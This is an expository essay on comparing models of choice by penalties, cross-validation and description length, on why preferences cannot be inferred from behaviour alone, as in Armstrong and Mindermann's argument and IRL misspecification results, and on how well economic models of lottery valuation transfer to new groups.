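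*Cross-validation* replaces the penalty with repeated out-of-sample tests. In the five-fold version, the analyst splits the data into five parts and uses each in turn to test a model fitted to the other four. A flexible model does worse than a simpler one only if fitting noise in four parts harms its predictions for the fifth. That happens less as the data grow, so cross-validation tends to favour more flexible models in larger samples, as Fudenberg and colleagues observed in their draft.

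### The length of a description

The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle treats a model as a code for writing down data. A good code gives likely records shorter descriptions than unlikely ones. If a record has probability P, its ideal length is −ln P. Any particular sequence of three fair coin flips has probability 1/8, so its ideal length is 2.08 nats, or three bits.

A model with adjustable parameters contains many probability distributions, so it needs a rule for turning them into one code. Cueva uses a rule that takes the model's best likelihood for every record that could have occurred and divides by the sum of them all. This gives

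description length = −ln L + ln(sum of the best likelihoods over all possible records).

The last term is the complexity penalty. It is large if the model could have fitted many different records well.

Nora chose tea over coffee three times. The host considers three models of her choices: Nora flips a coin, she leans towards tea to some unknown degree, or she leans towards either drink to some unknown degree. Under the last model, the highest likelihood is 1 for three teas, 1 for three coffees, and 4/27 for each of the six mixed records, which adds up to 2.89.

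| Model | Parameters | Best likelihood of three teas | Sum over all eight records | Penalty | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Leans towards tea | 1 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Leans either way | 1 | 1 | 2.89 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

AIC and BIC give the two one-parameter models the same score, because the models fit equally well and both criteria measure complexity by counting parameters. Description length also takes into account how many different sets of choices a model could fit well, so it favours the model that would have fitted three choices of coffee badly.

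For realistic models, summing over every possible data set is hopeless, and Cueva uses an approximation for large samples:

penalty ≈ (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change as its parameters θ change. The integral is large if moving the parameters through their range produces many distinguishable predictions. BIC keeps only the part of the penalty that grows with n. The rest hardly matters in a very large sample, but with the few dozen choices of a typical laboratory experiment it can determine which model is selected.

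Description length can also contradict Selten's score. Cueva reanalysed an experiment in which 96 people chose one of eight possible plans for a two-player game where each player could cooperate or defect. The best of five theories, which describes people as partly asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do, allowed three of the eight plans and covered 55 per cent of the people, so its predictive success was 0.18. Yet encoding the choices with this theory took about 7 per cent more space than treating all eight plans as equally likely. With logistic errors added, so that some misses counted as worse than others, the theory took about 11 per cent less space than that baseline.

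### Two theories with two parameters each

Cueva's central example compares two theories of risk, each with two parameters. In his version of expected utility, the utility of a prize x is (ω + x)^α. In the economist Menahem Yaari's *dual theory*, a person's utility is linear in money, but they distort probabilities, here by the formula w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

Cueva combined five probabilities with ten pairs of prizes between 0 and 1 to get 50 lotteries. He drew parameters at random, calculated the value a person with those parameters would give each lottery, and added random errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of the gap between the prizes. He made 10,000 data sets this way for each theory, fitted both theories to every data set, and recorded how often each criterion picked the theory used to generate the data.

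| True theory | AIC | BIC | Five-fold cross-validation | Description length | Complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% | 1.88 |
| Dual theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 5.12 |

When expected utility was true, AIC and BIC did no better than chance. Both criteria penalize expected utility and dual theory equally, so they select whichever fits better, and dual theory could often fit the random errors closely enough to be selected.

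Dual theory is more flexible because its parameters, γ and δ, change the weights in different ways, while in expected utility α and ω both control how cautious the person is. Under expected utility, someone with α = 0.2 and ω = 1.5 values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.449, and someone with α = 0.6 and ω = 0.5 values it at 0.447. Their valuations of a one-in-ten and a nine-in-ten chance are just as close, so with errors of 0.1 nobody could tell these two people apart. Over the whole range of parameters in the simulation, the value of the even chance ranges from 0.39 to 0.49 under expected utility and from 0.25 to 0.69 under dual theory.

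The penalties differ by 3.24, so MDL chooses dual theory only if the data are more than about 25 times as probable under it as under expected utility. Data that come from dual theory usually exceed this threshold easily, because expected utility can't reproduce them.

Cross-validation's poor performance is more surprising, since it is designed to detect overfitting. According to Cueva, the data barely constrain the parameters of expected utility, so its predictions for the held-out lotteries are unstable. Dual theory's predictions are steadier and can be more accurate, even though the theory is wrong.

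The result depends on the amount of noise. With very small errors, every criterion selects the right theory almost every time. With errors nearly twice as large as in the main simulation, MDL still recovers dual theory 89 per cent of the time, but as errors grow beyond that, it increasingly selects expected utility when dual theory is true. A host with good reason to expect dual theory would not want to penalize it so heavily when the data are this noisy.

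### The same formula with different lotteries

A formula's flexibility also depends on the questions asked. Cueva simplified both theories to one parameter each and tried three sets of 50 lotteries. The first was the original set, the second kept the probabilities but moved all the prizes into the range 0.3 to 0.7, and the third kept the prizes but moved all the probabilities into the range 0.32 to 0.42.

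| Lotteries | Penalty, expected utility | Penalty, dual theory | Simpler theory recovered by AIC and BIC | By cross-validation | By description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 2.18 | 98% | 97% | over 99% |
| Similar prizes | 0.19 | 2.18 | 88% | 56% | 99% |
| Similar probabilities | 1.97 | 0.04 | 88% | 49% | over 99% |

Someone with α = 0.5 values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.25, which is below the average prize by a quarter of the gap between the prizes. They value an even chance of 0.7 or 0.3 at 0.48, which is below the average by only a twentieth of the gap. Errors of a tenth of the gap easily hide a difference that small, so α has almost nothing left to explain. The similar probabilities also leave γ almost nothing to explain in dual theory, because they cluster around 0.37, the one probability that the simplified formula leaves undistorted whatever the value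 of γ.

An analyst can calculate these penalties before asking any questions. If they are far apart, she already knows that the usual criteria will tend to favor the more flexible theory.

### What changed with real people

Cueva also applied the criteria to real people's valuations, where we don't know which theory is true as we do in a simulation. The valuations came from the same 179 people that Fudenberg and colleagues had used, but this time included 25 lotteries over losses. Cueva chose a model for each person separately, and the table shows how many people each criterion assigned to each model.

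| Model | MDL | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prize | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 11 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Probability weights, one parameter | 86 | 29 | 49 | 26 |
| Probability weights, two parameters | 56 | 53 | 70 | 43 |
| Full prospect theory, four parameters | 15 | 76 | 44 | 78 |
| Other versions | 2 | 15 | 3 | 21 |

Nearly half the people need only one parameter to describe how they distort probabilities when models are compared by description length. AIC and cross-validation most often select the full theory.

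Nobody knows the true model for these people, so the table can't show that MDL is right. Cross-validation scored predictions for lotteries that the models hadn't seen, and the full theory predicted best for 78 people. That is a reason to keep the full theory for those people if the host only wants to know how they would value more lotteries of the same kind.

The counts also depend on the minimum size the analyst sets for the errors. Without a minimum, the complexity penalty becomes infinite when she estimates the size of the errors along with everything else. Cueva based the minimum on the experiment's answer sheets, which recorded valuations in steps of a twentieth of the difference between the prizes. Doubling the minimum would lower the penalty for each extra parameter by about 0.7, which would reduce the gap of 11.5 between the one-parameter weighting model and the full theory by about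 2.

This choice doesn't affect comparisons between models with the same number of parameters, such as Cueva's comparison of two theories of patience. *Hyperbolic discounting* lets people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, or both at the same rate. *Constant sensitivity* also lets them discount the distant future more steeply. On data from 67 people, constant sensitivity improved the log-likelihood by 0.30, from 53.85 to 54.15, but its complexity penalty under MDL was 0.94 higher. It therefore scored better on AIC, BIC and cross-validation, while hyperbolic discounting scored better on MDL. The two fitted curves are almost identical, so for delays like those in the experiment it makes little difference which one the host uses.

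### Simple in which language?

How simple a curve is depends partly on how the analyst describes it. The penalty Wilson uses gave the lemonade polynomial a score of about 332 when sugar was measured in spoonfuls. If a spoonful is 5 grams and the host measures in grams, the same curve scores about 29. The straight line still wins, but if the comparison were closer, the choice of unit could change the result.

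Changing the scale can turn a curve into a straight line. Suppose the host measures sugar in doublings, so that one, two, four and eight spoonfuls are equally spaced. A straight line on this scale predicts that going from four spoonfuls to eight improves the lemonade as much as going from one to two, while a straight line in spoonfuls predicts that it improves the lemonade four times as much. A host who prefers straight lines will therefore make different predictions depending on which scale he uses.

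Cueva's complexity penalty avoids part of this problem. It depends only on which probability distributions a model contains, so rescaling or renaming the parameters doesn't change it. But it measures the size of the family and ignores how contorted the members are. A model with a single member has a penalty of zero, because its probabilities for all possible records add up to 1. The host could fit the fourth-degree polynomial, fix its coefficients at the fitted values, call the result a theory and incur no penalty. Similarly, he could see Nora choose tea three times and then claim he had always theorized that she leans towards tea. The penalty protects him only if he chooses his list of models before he sees the data.

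Fudenberg and colleagues give another reason to prefer restrictive models. They argue that if a model rules out a great deal and still fits well, its structure is more likely to carry over to other settings. This is an empirical claim that needs out-of-domain tests. Whether the simplest account of someone's choices also describes what the person wants is a separate question.

### Theories with their usual parameters

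The host can restrict a theory by placing a prior on its parameters, for example one that favours tea because most earlier guests leaned towards it. The usual Bayesian score, the *marginal likelihood*, is the probability of the data averaged over that prior. If he thinks every probability of tea from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the marginal likelihood of three tea choices is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for a coin flip. If he considers only probabilities above one half, it rises to 0.47. The prior penalises flexibility by itself, since a model that spreads probability over many outcomes assigns less to the one that occurs.

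In another recent working paper, Einsiedler argues that such priors are part of a theory's content. Economists who use prospect theory, for example, expect γ to be well below 1. She therefore draws parameters from a prior based on earlier studies, without fitting them to the new data, and measures how well the resulting rule predicts on average.

This penalises vague priors more than the marginal likelihood does, because it averages the errors of the individual rules instead of the probabilities they give the data. For squared errors with normal noise, that amounts to averaging the log-likelihood. For Nora's three teas, the average log-likelihood is −3 if all probabilities of tea are equally plausible. That is worse than the coin flip's −2.08, although the marginal likelihood was higher for the vague prior than for the coin. If the prior is restricted to probabilities above one half, the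 average is −0.92, which is better than the coin's.

Einsiedler applied her measures to the same experiment's lotteries over gains. Without fitting, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness, and expected utility kept 85 per cent of a lower fitted figure. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the priors excluded most of what the formulas allowed. With its prior, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete, so the trade-off that Fudenberg and colleagues had found between these theories disappeared.

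Priors from earlier studies can also be wrong for the case at hand. They suited lotteries over losses less well than lotteries over gains. With its usual parameters, disappointment aversion achieved only 3 per cent of the completeness it reached when its parameters were fitted.

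## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes the person makes

Suppose Nora slightly prefers tea to coffee, with a utility gap of 0.5 in the logistic choice model. If both cups are equally close, she takes tea 62 per cent of the time. But she also tends to take the nearer cup, which adds 2 to that drink's appeal. Her host puts the coffee nearer every evening, so she takes coffee 82 per cent of the time. The host, who hasn't thought about nearness, estimates that she prefers coffee by 1.5.

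More choices would help him if Nora sometimes picked up the wrong cup at random, but her mistakes aren't random. After ten thousand evenings, his estimate will be very close to 1.5, and he will still be wrong about which drink she likes better. A *systematic mistake* like hers is a departure from a person's own preferences that recurs in a pattern and doesn't average out.

If the host swaps the cups so that the tea is nearer, Nora takes tea 92 per cent of the time. From the two percentages he can work out both numbers, 0.5 for tea and 2 for nearness. He can now predict her choices for either arrangement, but he still doesn't know whether her tendency to take the nearer cup is a mistake. Perhaps she isn't paying attention and would be glad if he reminded her about the tea. Or perhaps she would rather not stretch across the table, so she does want the nearer coffee and he should leave her alone.

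Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example of an action with two exactly opposite readings. A poker player has a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is sensible on the first reading but probably a mistake on the second, because she has misjudged his hand and is about to take his money.

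### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation and serves as a utility function. The planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the host would learn nothing new by watching Nora any longer.

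Their argument has four premises:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward function.
2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than those absurd ones.

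If all four are right, the observer can't identify the reasonable pair from behaviour and simplicity alone. He also has to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong, and he can't get that assumption from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a *normative assumption*.

The proof of the second premise takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed behaviour. For example, Nora first chose tea over coffee, then coffee over water, then cocoa over tea and lemonade. If her planner makes these choices regardless of her reward function, they are consistent with any reward function.

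| How Nora chooses | What the drinks are worth to her | What the host should serve |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the best drink on offer | Cocoa 1, tea 0.5, coffee 0, water −0.5, lemonade −1 | Cocoa |
| She takes the worst drink on offer | Cocoa −1, tea −0.5, coffee 0, water 0.5, lemonade 1 | Lemonade |
| She follows a fixed rule for each menu | 0 for every drink | Anything |

All three rows fit her choices perfectly. This ambiguity can have serious practical consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

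### Why simplicity doesn't help

Someone might dismiss the second and third rows as contrived, since scientists routinely reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. K denotes this length, p the planner, R the reward function and π the person's behaviour.

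Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can get π by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So π is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Starting from π, a few more short instructions produce three *degenerate* pairs:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
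- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose that in some programming language these conversions never add more than c bits. Then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c.

A similar result holds when the reward function is reversed. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of any reward function and then acts as p would. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c. So even if the observer found the right account of Nora, the account that reverses both her reward function and her planner would be about equally simple.

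These results need a language in which c is small. The claim would be false in a language invented to give the right pair a one-character name and everything else a very long one. Inventing that language does little to avoid the problem, though, because its designer would already have to know the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language.

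Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the program's running time as well as its length, but the fixed-rule pair runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours the pair with no reward at all. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but someone could divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

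### Is the reasonable pair complicated?

The fourth premise is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include such differences.

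But all of that detail is already in the behaviour, which any pair has to reproduce. The behaviour lacks only the judgment that the digits are irrelevant to what the chocolate is worth, and that judgment might have a short description. The conjecture therefore depends more on another of their arguments, that such judgments vary. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and even within one culture people disagree about which answers to certain questions about lotteries are rational. Some of them change their minds after hearing an argument. To specify one set of judgments, the observer has to say whose they are and when they were held.

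Even a small surplus matters. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely than the other. Nora's choices can't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict all of them equally well.

### Assuming something about the planner

We could restrict the planner by assuming, as we did earlier to recover a ranking from error-prone choices, that a person picks the better alternative more often than the worse one. Hardly anyone would object to excluding the Nora who always takes the worst drink. But the assumption fails when the coffee is always nearer. Nora then takes the drink she likes less 82 per cent of the time, so a host who relies on the assumption gets her ranking backwards.

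Researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes models of people who discount the near future especially steeply and of people with various attitudes to risk. It also reports a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. However, each model covers only the biases its designers thought to include.

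Another option is to learn the planner from cases where the reward is known. The host could ask Nora to fetch him some tea and count how often she comes back with the nearer coffee. He could then correct for the same mistake when she chooses for herself. This assumes she is equally careless in both cases, but people may be more or less careless with their own tea than with someone else's. Shah and colleagues tried a two-step method of this kind in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties.

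### Evidence other than choices

The host could also ask Nora. If she says she meant to take the tea, most people would accept that the coffee was a mistake.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what she says is also behaviour, so it fits many pairs of preferences and decision procedures. She might want coffee and also enjoy telling her host that she meant to take tea. Her remark helps him only if he assumes that it shows what she wants more reliably than the drink she took. This assumption is normative but modest, and I doubt many hosts would refuse to make it.

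The harder problem is deciding which remarks to trust. People's accounts of their own values change even with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. If someone changes her answer about a lottery after an argument, the second answer may be a correction she endorses, or she may have given in. Regret is also ambiguous, since Nora may regret the coffee because she wanted tea or because the coffee turned out to be bad.

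One could also infer what a person wants from how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for their poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but a reader of the code can tell whether she wants to win or lose. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

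People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them. Even the three-year-olds who handed a puppet the toy he liked agreed on what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and explain that people share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, which they didn't learn from behaviour alone. If so, the problem is solvable, and the task is to identify those assumptions.

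### A chooser with limited powers of thought

If many biases followed from a single principle, the reasonable pair might be simple. One candidate is *computational rationality*, the idea that people do the best they can with noisy perception and limited thought. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that it would help, because they expected it to be extremely hard to apply in practice and thought it would require human goals to match evolution's, which they don't.

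*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, a 2024 conference paper by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, avoids the problem about evolution by estimating the person's utility function from choices rather than assuming one. It models *context effects*, in which an extra option changes how people choose between the others. In its hypothetical example, 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding the London trip without coffee raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40 per cent. The logistic model can't produce this, because in that model an extra option always lowers the shares of the others.

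In their model, which builds on earlier work by Andrew Howes and colleagues, people have only a noisy estimate of each trip's utility, meaning how much they would like it. They also compare the trips feature by feature and sometimes get a comparison wrong. They then pick the trip with the highest expected utility, given these estimates and comparisons.

Including London without coffee among the options makes London with coffee more attractive because the two are easy to compare. Suppose the utilities of trips follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0. If you know only that one trip is better than another, its expected utility is 0.56. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, but Paris doesn't clearly beat either London trip. So people who are unsure of their estimates can reasonably lean towards London with coffee, even if their preferences haven't changed.

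The exact calculations are too slow for inference, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They compared the result with the ordinary logistic model and with a logistic model whose weights shift with the average features of the options on offer. They also combined the two ideas. The table shows each model's prediction error on choices it hadn't been fitted to, so lower numbers are better.

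| Choices between | Logistic | Logistic with shifting weights | Bounded chooser | Bounded chooser with shifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, by compactness | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combined model came first or joint first on three of the four data sets, but not on the cars, possibly because there were too few sets of options to train the networks well. On the rental properties, De Peuter and colleagues also simulated an interview with each of 75 participants, asking the 25 most informative questions one by one. From the first answer onwards, both versions of the bounded chooser predicted the remaining answers better than the logistic models did.

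De Peuter and colleagues also tested the inferred preferences more directly, using voting districts. Small groups had ranked six sets of districts from most to least compact, and the paper compared the inferred utilities with these rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The logistic model scored 0.16, the version with shifting weights 0.29 and the bounded chooser 0.62. This means the logistic model put roughly 58 per cent of pairs in the right order and the bounded chooser 81 per cent.

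The logistic model with shifting weights predicted choices between districts better than the bounded chooser did, yet its utilities matched the rankings far less well. A model can therefore predict people's choices well without finding what lies behind them. I wouldn't lean too heavily on this result, because there were only six rankings, and the utilities matched them only after the researchers regularised the models using their own expectations about the bounded chooser's parameters. Judging how compact a district looks is also rather different from wanting something.

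The model also assumes that a stable utility function lies behind the context effects. But someone might enjoy getting free coffee more when another traveller has to go without. For that person, the extra London trip really makes London with coffee more attractive, and a model that corrects for the shift would leave out part of what they want.

### When the choice model is wrong

Any model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong it can be before the inferred preferences are wrong too. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from what someone does over many steps. Skalse and Abate considered an analyst who has unlimited data but assumes a different choice model from the one the person follows.

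| Assumed choice model | Harmless errors, if only the best course of action must come out right | Harmless errors, if the whole ranking must come out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Logistic | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong overall rate of error |

Suppose Nora ranks cocoa above tea and tea above coffee. She takes cocoa 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The logistic model correctly puts cocoa first, but it assigns tea and coffee equal value because she takes them equally often. A host can use the model to serve Nora her favourite drink, but if the cocoa runs out, the model gives no reason to serve her tea rather than coffee.

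The analyst also needs to know how fast the person discounts the future. Suppose an espresso machine would give Nora pleasure worth 900 on the day she buys it, and cleaning it would give her displeasure worth 100 on every later day. If each day counts for 0.89 as much as the day before, the displeasure adds up to 809, which is less than 900, so she buys the machine. If each day counted for 0.91 as much, it would add up to 1,011, and she shouldn't buy it. An analyst who assumes 0.91 and sees her buy the machine will conclude that she likes it more, or minds cleaning less, than she really does.

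Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action alike. They proved that for all the standard choice models, any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5. In 2022, they had expected a slight error to do little harm. The distance can be this large because a reward function can contain huge gains and losses that cancel exactly at one discount rate but not at another, as the machine's nearly do. A slight error about what each action leads to can have the same effect.

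Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If Nora prefers tea by 0.01, she takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and if she prefers coffee by 0.01, she takes tea 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight error in the observed rate could make the host get her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate's scale does not measure how strong preferences are, so this is the largest possible error on it, even though Nora would hardly care which drink she got.

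These worst-case theorems show that no guarantee exists for reward functions in general, but not how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst may be able to avoid some of the bad cases by considering fewer reward functions, for example by excluding those in which enormous gains cancel enormous losses. The analyst then has to be confident that the true reward function is still among those considered.

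### What people compare

The choice model can also misrepresent what people compare. Researchers who train AI systems often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a shortfall they call *regret*.

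Suppose each clip shows a guest who starts five steps from the kitchen and wants to get there, and every step costs 1. In one clip he takes two steps towards the kitchen, and in the other two steps away from it. The rewards within each clip add up to −2, so on the usual assumption people should be indifferent. Regret also takes into account where he starts and ends:

regret = best total from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total from the end).

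The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With logistic errors, people who choose by regret would prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed they were adding up rewards would have to conclude that steps towards the kitchen are pleasant in themselves.

The two accounts also differ in how they treat luck. If someone wins the lottery with a ticket that was a bad bet, the purchase rates as excellent when judged by total reward but poor when judged by regret.

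Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons based on regret, an analyst can recover a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one. Comparisons based on summed rewards don't guarantee this, for example if people never make errors. They also collected comparisons from people in a simple grid-based game. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did, and the reward functions inferred with it led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences. But one game is limited evidence, and people can judge regret only if they know what the best behaviour would have been.

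### Which assumptions can evidence test?

We can test empirically whether people compare clips by regret, whether they discount the near future steeply, whether an inferior London trip draws them to the better one, and whether Nora takes the nearer cup. Each claim predicts behaviour, so an out-of-sample test can provide evidence against it.

Calling the pull of the nearer cup a mistake is a judgement, and so is saying that a lucky gambler still chose badly. Predictive tests can't settle these questions, because the degenerate pairs also predict behaviour perfectly. Whether to trust what people say about themselves is partly an empirical question and partly a judgement. We can test whether Nora gives the same answer next week, but not whether her answer should count for more than her choice.

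Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets people to buy something they had never wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the purchases fit two accounts equally well. The advertisement may have given people a new desire, which they now satisfy sensibly, or it may have overridden the desires they had and still have. The advertiser did them a service by selling them the product only if the first account is right.

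## Extending the fitted function to unfamiliar alternatives

Suppose the host's utility function now predicts Nora's choices at his table very well, and he has corrected it for her habit of taking the nearer cup. On her last evening, he takes her to a restaurant that serves none of his five drinks, and he has to order for her while she parks the car. His function assigns a number to every drink on the menu, but all his evidence comes from her choices among the five drinks he served at home.

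### At home and away

The host runs an out-of-sample test when he predicts tomorrow's choice at home from last week's. Predicting a choice at the restaurant is an *out-of-domain test*, in which the new observations come from a different population or a different kind of situation, and a function can pass one of these tests but fail the other.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on people's valuations of lotteries. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of subjects in 14 earlier papers, one of which covered 30 countries. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 valuations, all for lotteries with two prizes.

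They compared two economic theories with two general-purpose methods. Expected utility had one parameter, and cumulative prospect theory had four, including a separate one for losses. The general-purpose methods were a random forest and *kernel regression*, which predicts a lottery's value mainly from the valuations of similar lotteries.

Within a group, the general-purpose methods did slightly better. Each of them beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups under cross-validation. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times the random forest's.

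Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. The *transfer error* is the model's error on the new group. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also divided it by a benchmark:

normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model ÷ smallest error of any of the models when fitted to the new group itself.

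A value of 1 means the transferred model did as well as the best model fitted directly to the new data. The table gives the range containing the middle 90 per cent of these values.

| Model | Average error within a group, relative to the forest | Normalised transfer error, 5th percentile | Normalised transfer error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 | 2.62 |
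| Kernel regression | About 1 | 1.02 | 5.33 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 | 6.42 |

All four models transfer almost perfectly in the best cases, but the general-purpose methods make much larger errors than the others in the worst. Expected utility has the lowest upper limit on error, although it was the least accurate on data like those it was fitted to. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35 per cent of the pairs, though seldom by much. In the worst pair, its error was almost 33 times prospect theory's.

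Andrews and colleagues prove that these ranges cover the error for a 45th group with a probability of at least 86 per cent. They assume that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect the new one to differ from the others in any particular way. If we draw a training group and a test group at random from all 45, the chance that neither is the new one is 43/45, so the bound is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) had a looser bound and called the same ranges 81 per cent forecast intervals.

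Exchangeability fails if, for example, researchers run their experiments where they expect large effects and someone then applies the results elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues therefore also let the new group come from a different source. Prospect theory's worst-case upper limit stayed below the random forest's however different they allowed that source to be.

### New people or new lotteries

Overfitting is the obvious possible explanation. A study cited by Andrews and colleagues found that houses whose numbers end in 4 sell at a discount of about 2 per cent in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents. If some subjects similarly disliked certain digits in a lottery, a random forest could learn this from their choices and wrongly predict it for everyone else. The economic theories have no parameter for digits, so they couldn't overfit in this way.

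In the study of 30 countries, 29 groups valued the same 28 lotteries, and the remaining group valued 24 of them. If the random forest had been learning quirks of particular groups, it should have transferred badly here too. But the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across the models.

Andrews and colleagues explain this with an example. One group values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3, and a second group values the same lottery at 4. Any model that fits the first group predicts 3 for the second and misses by 1. A theory of risk has no advantage here, because the prediction doesn't require extrapolating from one lottery to another, and a flexible method can store a value for each lottery.

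A third group values a lottery at 11 when it pays 20 with a probability of one in ten and 10 otherwise. With the expected utility formula used earlier, the first group's valuation implies an α of about 0.58, which predicts a value just under 11. After training on its one observation, a decision tree, the building block of a random forest, predicts 3 for every lottery, including this one, which can't pay less than 10.

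Statisticians distinguish *model shift*, where people respond differently to the same lotteries, from *covariate shift*, where the lotteries themselves change. Andrews and colleagues isolated covariate shift by pooling the subjects from all 30 countries. They then fitted each model to the valuations of a single lottery and predicted the valuations of another. The economic theories' advantage was even larger than in the main test.

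They also tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's, using the lotteries but not the valuations. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.76, against 2.57 for the best constant guess. The most useful yes-or-no predictor was whether the larger prize varied among the training lotteries. In three groups, the larger prize was the same in every lottery. When one of those groups supplied the training data, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise.

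A random forest trained on only one pair of prizes has no data on how people value a larger prize, whereas prospect theory has a formula for that value. The formula transfers well only because it roughly matches how people choose, at least in experiments with two-prize lotteries. A theory with a bad formula would give equally definite predictions for larger prizes, but they would be less accurate.

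### Learning from many experiments

Training a flexible method on many different situations can also help, because it leaves few unfamiliar cases. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, the random forest's range of transfer errors shrank considerably, although the theories still performed better.

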